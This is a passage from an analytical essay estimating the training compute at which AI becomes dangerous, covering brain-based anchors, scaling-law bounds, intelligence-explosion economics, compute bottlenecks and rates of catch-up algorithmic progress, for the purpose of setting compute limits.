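The most technical objection to the gaming PC estimate comes from Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computing hardware and debated the estimate with Byrnes. Cannell accepts about 10^14 synaptic events per second but argues that a graphics chip can't process them efficiently. A neuron can have thousands of connections and still connect to only a tiny fraction of the brain's other neurons, while graphics chips are fast at dense arithmetic, in which every number in a large grid matters. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would, by Cannell's estimate, raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP per second.

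Moving the data would also be slow. A brain's synapses both store information and compute with it, while a graphics chip has to fetch data from separate memory. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized model would need to fetch 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12, so the model would need about 100 of them.

Byrnes replies that the brain's wiring is a poor guide to the wiring a program needs. He compares the cost of a single thought. If a tenth of the cortex deals with language and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain spends

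0.1 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^12 FLOP.

He puts the comparable amount of computation for GPT-3 at 3 × 10^11, a tenth as much. Cannell uses different estimates for both amounts and finds them roughly equal. The comparison also assumes that GPT-3's thoughts are worth as much as a person's, which is doubtful.

Cannell's point about memory is harder to answer for a lone PC than for a data centre. A server running many copies of a model can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all of them, which reduces the memory traffic per copy. Someone running a single copy at home gets no such saving. But even if Cannell is right about everything, 100 gaming cards is a small cluster compared with the tens of thousands of chips in a large training run.

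### What evolution had already done

A baby may be born with expectations about faces, language and the way objects move, and its brain has a structure that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. The lifetime calculation includes none of that work. Someone who had to rediscover the structure could use far more than 10^24 FLOP before the training run began.

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which limits how much inherited structure there can be. Byrnes thinks the part relevant to intelligence is simple enough for a small team to work out by trial and error. This limit is good evidence that the final design could be short, but not that it would be easy to find. Cotra considered a model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, trained over horizons of years, and still got a median estimate of 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

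### An estimate without a date

The minimum cost of dangerous AI depends on when it is built and who builds it, so it can't be derived from the brain's computing speed alone. If estimates of that speed are right, some algorithm can do what people do with about 10^15 FLOP per second. Nobody knows that algorithm, so a developer can't use the figure to budget for current methods. The figure isn't a lower bound either, since a better design might need less. Carlsmith says his methods aren't direct guides to the minimum compute needed.

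One reason to take this gap seriously is that an earlier forecast failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and predicted strong AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. Supercomputers did reach it, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that making such a forecast requires knowing how much computing power will be available, how fast the understanding of intelligence will improve, and how much computing power AI takes at each level of understanding. He wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the last of these.

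Byrnes acknowledges this weakness, and says that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. This is roughly how companies have built AI so far. In early 2023, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that running a human-level system would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. That is 3,000 times his figure, even though the Metaculus test was easier than the von Neumann standard. Byrnes suggests that the forecasters may have been picturing a very large language model.

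### Extrapolating from current methods

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) take a "direct approach" that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. They ask how much compute a language model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a person's. (Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, is not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*.) They reason that a model that can write, say, a whole scientific paper that experts can't distinguish from a real one must be about as competent as the people who write such papers.

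Their method starts from a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest is the gap between the model and a real writer, and every token gives a judge a little evidence of that gap. An ideal judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs on average 1.76 units of evidence. A human judge is slower by some factor, so

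tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × slowdown ÷ gap per token.

The middle of their assumptions is a slowdown of about 53 and a text of about 21,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. For the judge to need that much text, the gap must be

1.76 × 53 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 0.0044.

Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, had a gap of roughly 0.24, or 55 times too large. In the scaling law that Barnett and Besiroglu use, the gap shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.154. Making it 55 times smaller therefore takes

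55^(1 ÷ 0.154) ≈ 2 × 10^11 times as much compute, or about 10^35 FLOP.

This estimate is very sensitive to the scaling law. Raising the exponent from 0.154 to 0.18 would lower it to about 3 × 10^33. The law would also have to hold across many orders of magnitude that nobody has tested.

Barnett and Besiroglu call their result a soft upper bound. A model must be competent if nobody can distinguish it from an expert, but it can also be competent without passing for one. A Go program, for example, may win every game with moves no human would play. Training models to succeed at tasks may also be far cheaper than training them to imitate people. However, the bound applies only to human-level ability. A model that perfectly imitated human experts would be as good as those experts, but outperforming all of them would take more than imitation.

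| Estimate | Training compute | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain-like ratio | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 20 minutes |
| Lifetime calculation, unadjusted | 10^24 FLOP | 6 hours |
| Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor | 10^28 FLOP | 6 years |
| Cotra, short horizons | 10^31 FLOP | 6,400 years |
| Cotra, medium horizons | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 19 million years |
| Direct approach, middle assumptions | 10^35 FLOP | 64 million years |
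| Cotra, long horizons | 10^38 FLOP | 64 billion years |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 FLOP | 64 trillion years |

The times assume 50% utilisation. The first two rows depend on an algorithm that nobody has. Cotra's figures assume 2020 methods, and the direct approach uses a 2022 scaling law.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Cotra's 2020 forecast put the median date for a transformative model at around 2050, which now looks late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to the forecast's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real gain was about 200%. Together with growth in compute, this made the effective size of the largest training runs grow by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

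Alexander argues that the choice of anchor made little difference to the forecast. That is reasonable for predicting a date, because with growth of 10.7 times a year, an extra factor of 1,000 adds only about three years. But that factor could determine whether a fixed limit on compute works at all.

He also thinks that progress has ruled out the shortest horizons, since models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours and are still not generally intelligent. But Cotra's horizon describes feedback during training, while METR's describes the tasks a finished model can do. Training with quick feedback might still produce a model that can work for a day. The 27-hour horizons that METR reported in November 2026 are therefore weak evidence against short training horizons, and may even be evidence for them.

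The direct approach has proved a loose bound, at least for software. Under its scaling law and middle assumptions, an expert should be able to recognise the writing of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP after about 850 tokens, or roughly twice that if training has become three times as efficient each year since 2022. Yet models trained with about that much compute can do a great deal of skilled work, and they have become competent at tasks with checkable answers long before they can imitate human writing perfectly.

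Adjusting Cotra's anchors for better methods gives a rough current estimate. Threefold gains each year from 2020 to 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about 700. That lowers the lifetime anchor from 10^28 to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Leading developers have probably used more compute than that without producing a superintelligence. The short-horizon anchor falls from 10^31 to about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take nine years on 100,000 H100s.

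A plausible guess is that training a superintelligence directly with 2026 methods would take around 10^28 FLOP, though anything from 10^26 to 10^30 would be unsurprising. A human-level system should take less, perhaps close to 10^26, because 2026 models are already near or above human level at much well-specified computer work. A system that outperforms a large organisation might need no more training than a human-level one, but it would need enough chips to run thousands of copies and some way to stop them all making the same mistakes.

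All three guesses assume that developers keep using roughly the present kind of model. Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's forecast partly because he expected a new approach to make her calculations irrelevant. According to Alexander, nothing that drastic had happened by February 2026. Byrnes still expects a new approach, and thinks it could come from a start-up or a university group, since people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. AI systems that can run such experiments themselves make an early discovery more likely.

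## Which threshold should set the minimum

Training a superintelligence directly might take around 10^28 FLOP. A model that doubles a leading company's pace of AI research takes around 10^26, and one that might help a novice with a biological weapon takes perhaps 2 × 10^25. A government that wants to keep dangerous AI out of reach has to decide which of these thresholds to plan around. Barnett in effect chooses the lowest, because his definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers systems that could cause a catastrophe, help build such a system, or be modified into either kind.

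### Conditions joined by "or"

The cheapest condition sets the floor under such a definition:

floor(A or B or C) = min(floor A, floor B, floor C)

If the definition joined its conditions with "and" instead of "or", the floor would be at least the compute needed for the most demanding condition. Leaving weapons aside for now, the floor under Barnett's definition is at most 10^26 FLOP, the figure for speeding up AI research. The estimate for superintelligence doesn't affect this result, and the floor would stay the same even if that estimate were fifty times too high.

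Uncertainty pulls the floor down further. Suppose each of three conditions has a 30% chance of costing less than 10^25 FLOP. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one condition costs less is

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%.

In practice they are linked, because a better training method would reduce the compute needed for all three, so the right figure is between 30% and 66%. But someone who expects each condition to take more than 10^25 FLOP to meet could still expect the definition to take less. Every condition on the list therefore needs a good justification.

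### The argument for starting at AI research

Barnett's case for including systems that help with AI research rests on three premises:

1. Automated AI research can produce a superintelligence.
2. It can do so mainly by running existing models, without another giant training run.
3. Once somebody has trained a model that can do the research, nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

If all three are true, a government that waits until somebody is about to train a superintelligence will act too late, because the means of producing one would already exist and the government could not get rid of them. Restraint would have to begin at the cheaper threshold. Barnett adds that developers may be especially tempted to cross that threshold, because a system that does research is less obviously dangerous than one that can attack people.

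### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Better AI systems do more and better research, which produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop could compress years of progress into months without any new chips. The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find.

Economists express the balance as a number, r. If doubling all the research done so far also doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.

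In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at those values and with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Full automation doesn't guarantee this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that a machine able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion if returns diminish fast enough or some other input runs short. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research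 at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it seems to be rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that r combines: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and how much work it gets out of each chip. Both have to improve quickly for an explosion to occur. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still need people would limit overall progress, and if only the share of tasks grew, a company would be spreading the same chips over more work. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of them. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high if those chips are scarce.

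A self-sustaining explosion therefore has roughly a 50% chance at best. But the first premise doesn't depend on one, because automated researchers could also reach superintelligence more slowly with the help of new chips, as human researchers presumably would. This slower route weakens the case for urgency more than the case for the cheaper threshold.

### The dispute over experiments

The claim that running existing models is enough is more doubtful, because AI research also uses chips to test ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection with a standard formula from economics:

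pace = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, with both set to 1 for a leading company today. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers can't push the pace above

2^(−1/ρ) × C.

The last column applies the same limit to a group with a hundredth of the company's compute for experiments.

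| ρ | Highest pace for a leading company (today = 1) | Highest pace with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 0.06 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Sceptics at Epoch AI took a value of about −0.4 from studies of American manufacturing, which would cap progress at six times today's pace. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely. The manufacturing studies cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, while automation would multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best.

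Forethought gives most weight to the argument that there are many ways to improve AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. For example, researchers might learn to extrapolate from tiny experiments or design much better ones. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative. Forethought replies that software progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of those experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

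Another explanation for that record, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that much of the progress came from the growth in training runs itself. Some methods help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. A company that stopped increasing its training compute would lose this source of progress. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly found that the improvements that matter most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

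Growth in training compute can't fully explain why models improve. Epoch AI acknowledges that models improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Forethought and Epoch AI's author also disagree less than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. Epoch AI's author, who leans towards strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar outcome at about 15%.

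### What the data show about experiments

Past spending by AI companies hasn't settled the dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for compute. A result above 1 means fairly easily, and zero means not at all. The same 27 observations gave 2.58 when Whitfill and Wu assumed that total compute matters, and roughly zero when they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments matters. They also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, because they had only one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024.

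Ho and Whitfill show how much a shortage of experiments could matter. They calculate r as the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, with compute given two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. For OpenAI, with all growth rates in natural logarithms, that is

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

If AI adds labour while the number of chips stays fixed, only a third of this counts and r falls to about 0.3. The same reduction brings the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold acceleration from those estimates, so their result depends on experiments not being a bottleneck, and they call the evidence on this mixed.

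The 1.1 in the calculation corresponds to software efficiency tripling each year. Epoch AI's more recent guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. A tenfold gain would raise the reduced r to about 0.7. Reaching 1 would take a gain of about 33 times a year, which is within Epoch AI's interval but well above its central guess.

AI could also make more progress with a limited number of experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts directed experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100. To reach the same score, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

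Under Cotra's square-root formula, 2.3 times as much experiment compute makes the search for new methods only 1.5 times as fast. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months for another year, it would reach about 37, and the search would be about six times as fast. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, and a test on a single H100 can't show whether an idea still works in a run on 50,000 of them. If the sceptics are right, the most important skill is choosing what to test at that size.

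The dispute affects leading companies more than small groups. At ρ = −0.2, a leading company with unlimited AI researchers could do research up to 32 times as fast as it does today, while a group with a hundredth of its experiment compute could not reach a third of that company's current pace. The second premise is therefore plausible for an actor with tens of thousands of chips, but for a small group it holds only if ρ is very close to zero or the research needs hardly any experiments.

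### Whether anyone can prove a model is gone

The third premise is the strongest. During training, developers spread copies of the weights over many chips and save many intermediate versions. Barnett points out that a developer might secretly keep a copy, which would be much easier than stealing one from outside. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government.

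But the danger from a hidden copy is limited by the chips available to run it. If governments monitored every large cluster, a hidden automated researcher could run only a few copies and a few experiments. Barnett accepts that governments could fall back on monitoring how models are used, but he thinks they would then have to watch even small clusters, which might be prohibitively difficult. The difficulty is greatest for models that are dangerous on a handful of chips. A model that can talk a novice through making a weapon is a clearer example than one that needs a data centre to make progress in research.

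### How much the definition lets in

Barnett would let people keep using existing AI systems because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But if the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic counts as substantial help, existing models already meet his definition, and his plan would have to include monitoring their use now. If it doesn't, the threshold is higher than 10^26 FLOP by an unknown amount. Barnett says that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself, and that there are no clear points of no return. He concludes that governments should act early, which is reasonable advice but doesn't give a numerical threshold.

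The clause about modification is even wider. With no limit on the modification, every model qualifies, since somebody could take a language model from 2019 and train it for another 10^28 FLOP. To exclude anything, the clause needs a budget:

a model counts if modifying it costs less than the actor in question can spend.

An evaluator can test this version. OpenAI did so for biology when it tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous, but its test covered only the methods of 2025. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an individual improvement made after pre-training usually raises performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. If somebody discovered an improvement equivalent to 30 times the compute after a model's release, a model trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, the central guess for weapons assistance. Later modification could therefore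 lower the floor by a factor of 30, or more if several improvements add up.

A floor that low would cover many useful models, including gpt-oss-120b, which is at about seven times the limit. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem as a trade-off between use and misuse. A model that knows no virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to students and to scientists working on treatments. Restricting open-weight models would also make them harder for outsiders to scrutinise and leave more power with a few companies.

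Enforcement would also be burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* compares it to controlling the spread of nuclear weapons, which took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Barnett replies to complaints about lost benefits that people could keep the AI they already have. That works only if the definition excludes existing models, which is now in doubt.

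### Whether danger is a fixed level

Every floor so far assumes that a system becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* defends this assumption against the objection that perhaps the danger depends on whether responsible organisations stay ahead of careless or malicious ones. If a gaming PC could run a human-level system, a giant data centre could presumably run something far more capable. Byrnes replies that the organisations with the best systems might not use them to protect everyone else, because they fail to coordinate, because attack is easier than defence, or because they aren't trying. He compares this with gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous and continues even though many clever people and powerful institutions have an interest in stopping it. He thinks the ability to start a pandemic is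 mainly a matter of absolute capability.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how both views can be partly right. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. When costs fall like this, more people can afford a given ability (the "access effect"), and everyone can get a better model for the same money (the "performance effect").

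Suppose efficiency improves tenfold. An ability that used to take 10^26 FLOP now takes 10^25, so a smaller company can afford it. But a leader that still uses 10^26 gets a model that would previously have taken 10^27, so it still has ten times the smaller company's effective compute. If danger depends on capability relative to the leader, better methods available to everyone don't make the smaller company more dangerous, but if danger begins at a fixed level, such as the ability that used to take 10^26 FLOP, the smaller company can now reach it.

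Leaders can also pull further ahead by spending more or keeping their methods secret, but they can lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the best one is hardly better than a cheap one. Help with a known pathogen may have a similar ceiling. Once a model can guide someone through every step, a more capable model adds little for the attacker, and the leader's better model matters only if it helps with defence.

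The right measure therefore depends on the harm. A replicator's survival and a cyberattack's success both depend largely on how good the defenders are, so the measure for both should be largely relative. A better AI model elsewhere helps a person infected with an engineered virus only if somebody has used it to make and deliver a treatment.

### Adapting before a capability spreads

A limit aimed at a fixed level of ability covers more people each year as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues note that 29 organisations had, by 2024, trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. They expect such limits to eventually cover individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner imagines that building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a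 large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Bernardi and colleagues propose that society also reduce the harm a given capability can do. They describe three ways a company can defend against a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails. It can make the attack harder to attempt, for instance by hiding employees' contact details. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand.

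Toner adds a deadline. Leading companies usually reach a dangerous capability first, and the interval before it becomes widely available is an "adaptation buffer". Adaptation works if

time from clear warning to wide availability > time needed to put defences in place.

Governments can lengthen the left-hand side by delaying the release of weights or by getting earlier warnings, for example from uplift trials. They can shorten the right-hand side by preparing. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines that work against many strains, and helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, so part of it has passed.

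She doesn't claim that adaptation would always be enough. If AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, since nobody has experience of adapting to machines more capable than humans. Adaptation is therefore a reason not to use weapons assistance as the basis for a permanent limit, but it is no reason to worry less about superintelligence or the automated research that could produce it.

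### Harms that favour the attacker

Even for misuse, a long buffer doesn't help much if defence is inherently harder than attack. AI can speed up the work of both hackers and security teams, because most of it is digital. But in biology, Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, yet a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Pilz and colleagues add that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They recommend that governments respond early to capabilities that strongly favour attack, and prepare ways to restrict their spread.

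Better defences could raise the minimum by removing a condition from the list. If society could reliably contain an outbreak started by a novice, AI help with known pathogens would no longer count as catastrophic, and the minimum would rise from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the 10^26 needed to speed up AI research substantially. Hardening computer systems would still be worth doing, but it wouldn't raise the minimum while biological weapons remained the route to catastrophe that needed the least compute.

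Until those biological defences exist, the minimum for small groups should be the cost of a model that can assist with weapons, because such groups can do a great deal of harm with one model and a few chips. For companies and governments with tens of thousands of chips, the minimum should be the cost of a model that substantially accelerates AI research, because they could plausibly turn it into something much more dangerous. The cost of training a superintelligence directly shouldn't set the minimum for either. A single limit for everyone must use the lower of the two figures, even though this will stop some models that are dangerous only in the hands of a small group.

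## How fast the cost floors fall and what the gaps are worth in years

The estimates for weapons assistance, AI research and superintelligence are all for 2026, and all will fall. A government that sets a compute limit below the lowest estimate needs to know how long the limit will stay below it.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

People use "algorithmic progress" for two different rates. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. Frontier progress is the yearly gain that better algorithms give to the most capable models at a fixed amount of compute. If the leading company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP this year and another developer matches it next year with 10^25 FLOP, catch-up progress was tenfold, even if the leading company's own models hardly improved.

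Once somebody has reached a threshold, its cost floor falls at the catch-up rate, because the required ability stays the same while methods improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysis by Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, gives several reasons why followers may progress faster than leaders. A follower knows that the goal is possible, may know how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model to write training data.

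### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pre-training compute language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a roughly threefold drop each year. This estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because the data end before reasoning models and leave out post-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability and relates it to compute:

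capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute improves a model, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. Suppose b rises by 6 points in a year. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, the year's progress is equivalent to 10^0.6, or about four, times the compute. If ten times the compute adds only 6 points, the same progress is equivalent to ten times the compute. The result is therefore very sensitive to k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. Their main estimate was about sixfold a year. They also tried measuring the fall in compute directly, which gave estimates from 2× to 400× with a median of about 10×, but they trusted this method less.

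Scher relied mainly on the direct method. For each of 13 levels of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute each year. The mean, weighted by how much he trusted each level, was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

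As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. Even if the two had scored the same, the training compute needed for that score would have fallen at a rate of about 40× a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

### Objections to the higher figures

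Scher's individual slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. A critic thought this wide range showed the method was unreliable, and pointed out that one slope exceeded 10^16 when Scher included models with less certain compute figures. Scher answered that he didn't trust any one number either, but that even the lower results were generally above the 3× a year he used to believe.

The critic also suspected that two inefficiently trained models had inflated the result. Many people think the developers of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, which would make those models easy to match with less. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell to 44×. The critic accepted that the two models didn't explain the result, but still thought the change in the mean was large for so few data points.

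Waste also matters for cost floors, because most known figures are loose upper bounds. Part of the early fall from such a figure comes from removing waste, which can happen only once.

Newer models may also look better than they are, because companies tune them to benchmarks and test questions leak into the training data. Reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to inference by thinking longer before they answer. Scher thinks this hardly matters for misuse, and cites a paper in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic thought running costs do matter for the harder tasks people now pay models to do. They would certainly matter to a self-replicating AI that has to pay for its own computing, or to a company running 300,000 AI researchers.

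### Where the gains come from

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that algorithms have improved nearly as fast as these rates suggest. He says he is no expert on training language models, but estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of two or three to mixture-of-experts designs and a factor of less than 1.5 to five other well-known changes combined.

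He thinks the threefold estimate is mostly an artefact of bigger training runs, since the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale. He suspects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts some work twice in his guess of a roughly fourfold rate. If a company buys more chips, loses utilisation because the chips communicate poorly, and then fixes the problem, the fix already shows up as more compute.

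Better data probably explains much of the remaining progress. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's public training recipe and dataset. From 2019 to 2025, better data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better recipes a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

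Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 but costs $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests splitting this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP required, which on his split fell 40-fold, or 1.7× a year.

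| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, nanochat | Small models matching GPT-2 | 1.7× |
| Patel and Han | Small models from public recipes and data | 1.9× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models of 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models scored on many benchmarks | 6× |
| Epoch AI | The author's overall guess | 10× (2× to 50×) |
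| Scher | Models of 2023–2025, including post-training | 16× to 60×; overall guess 20× (2× to 200×) |

The lowest rates come from small models without modern post-training. Scher's rates come from finished products, and he deliberately kept models trained on other models' outputs because a real follower would use such outputs too. The actor's starting point therefore affects both where the floor begins and how fast it falls. A rate of 20× is a reasonable guess for a group that can download strong models and learn from them, but the rate might be closer to 3× for a group that had to work without them.

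Epoch AI gives another reason to doubt any exact figure, which is that some models of progress wrongly assume all companies have equally good methods at a given date. Correcting this could lower one published estimate of the rate of progress by up to a factor of nine.

### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher also predicted that within a year somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20× reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. His critic made a similar forecast of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13× reduction, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24, but added that this test would tend to overstate catch-up progress.

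The date has passed without a clear answer. Settling the question would require a model with known training compute near 2 × 10^23 FLOP and a score on the same version of the index, but Scher expected the index's mix of tests to change.

The closest evidence comes from *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) by Magic, a company that builds coding models. Magic trained a base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training, and matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. Training took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, around half of what GPT-3 took, and cost about $500,000. This is slightly below Scher's central figure, and the model Magic matched is a later one than V3.2-Exp. But Magic compared how well the two base models predict text they haven't seen, while the index tests finished models on tasks. Post-training could widen or close the gap between the two models.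 The result makes Scher's forecast more believable but doesn't confirm it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer leading companies' progress mostly from finished products. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a record of its base models' loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. Loss here means how badly a model predicts a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

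Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

The bend may reflect slow earlier progress as much as fast recent progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, which fits that account. If gw is right, the steep line is partly catch-up and shouldn't be extended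 far into the future. Mowshowitz also notes that the set of test code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period.

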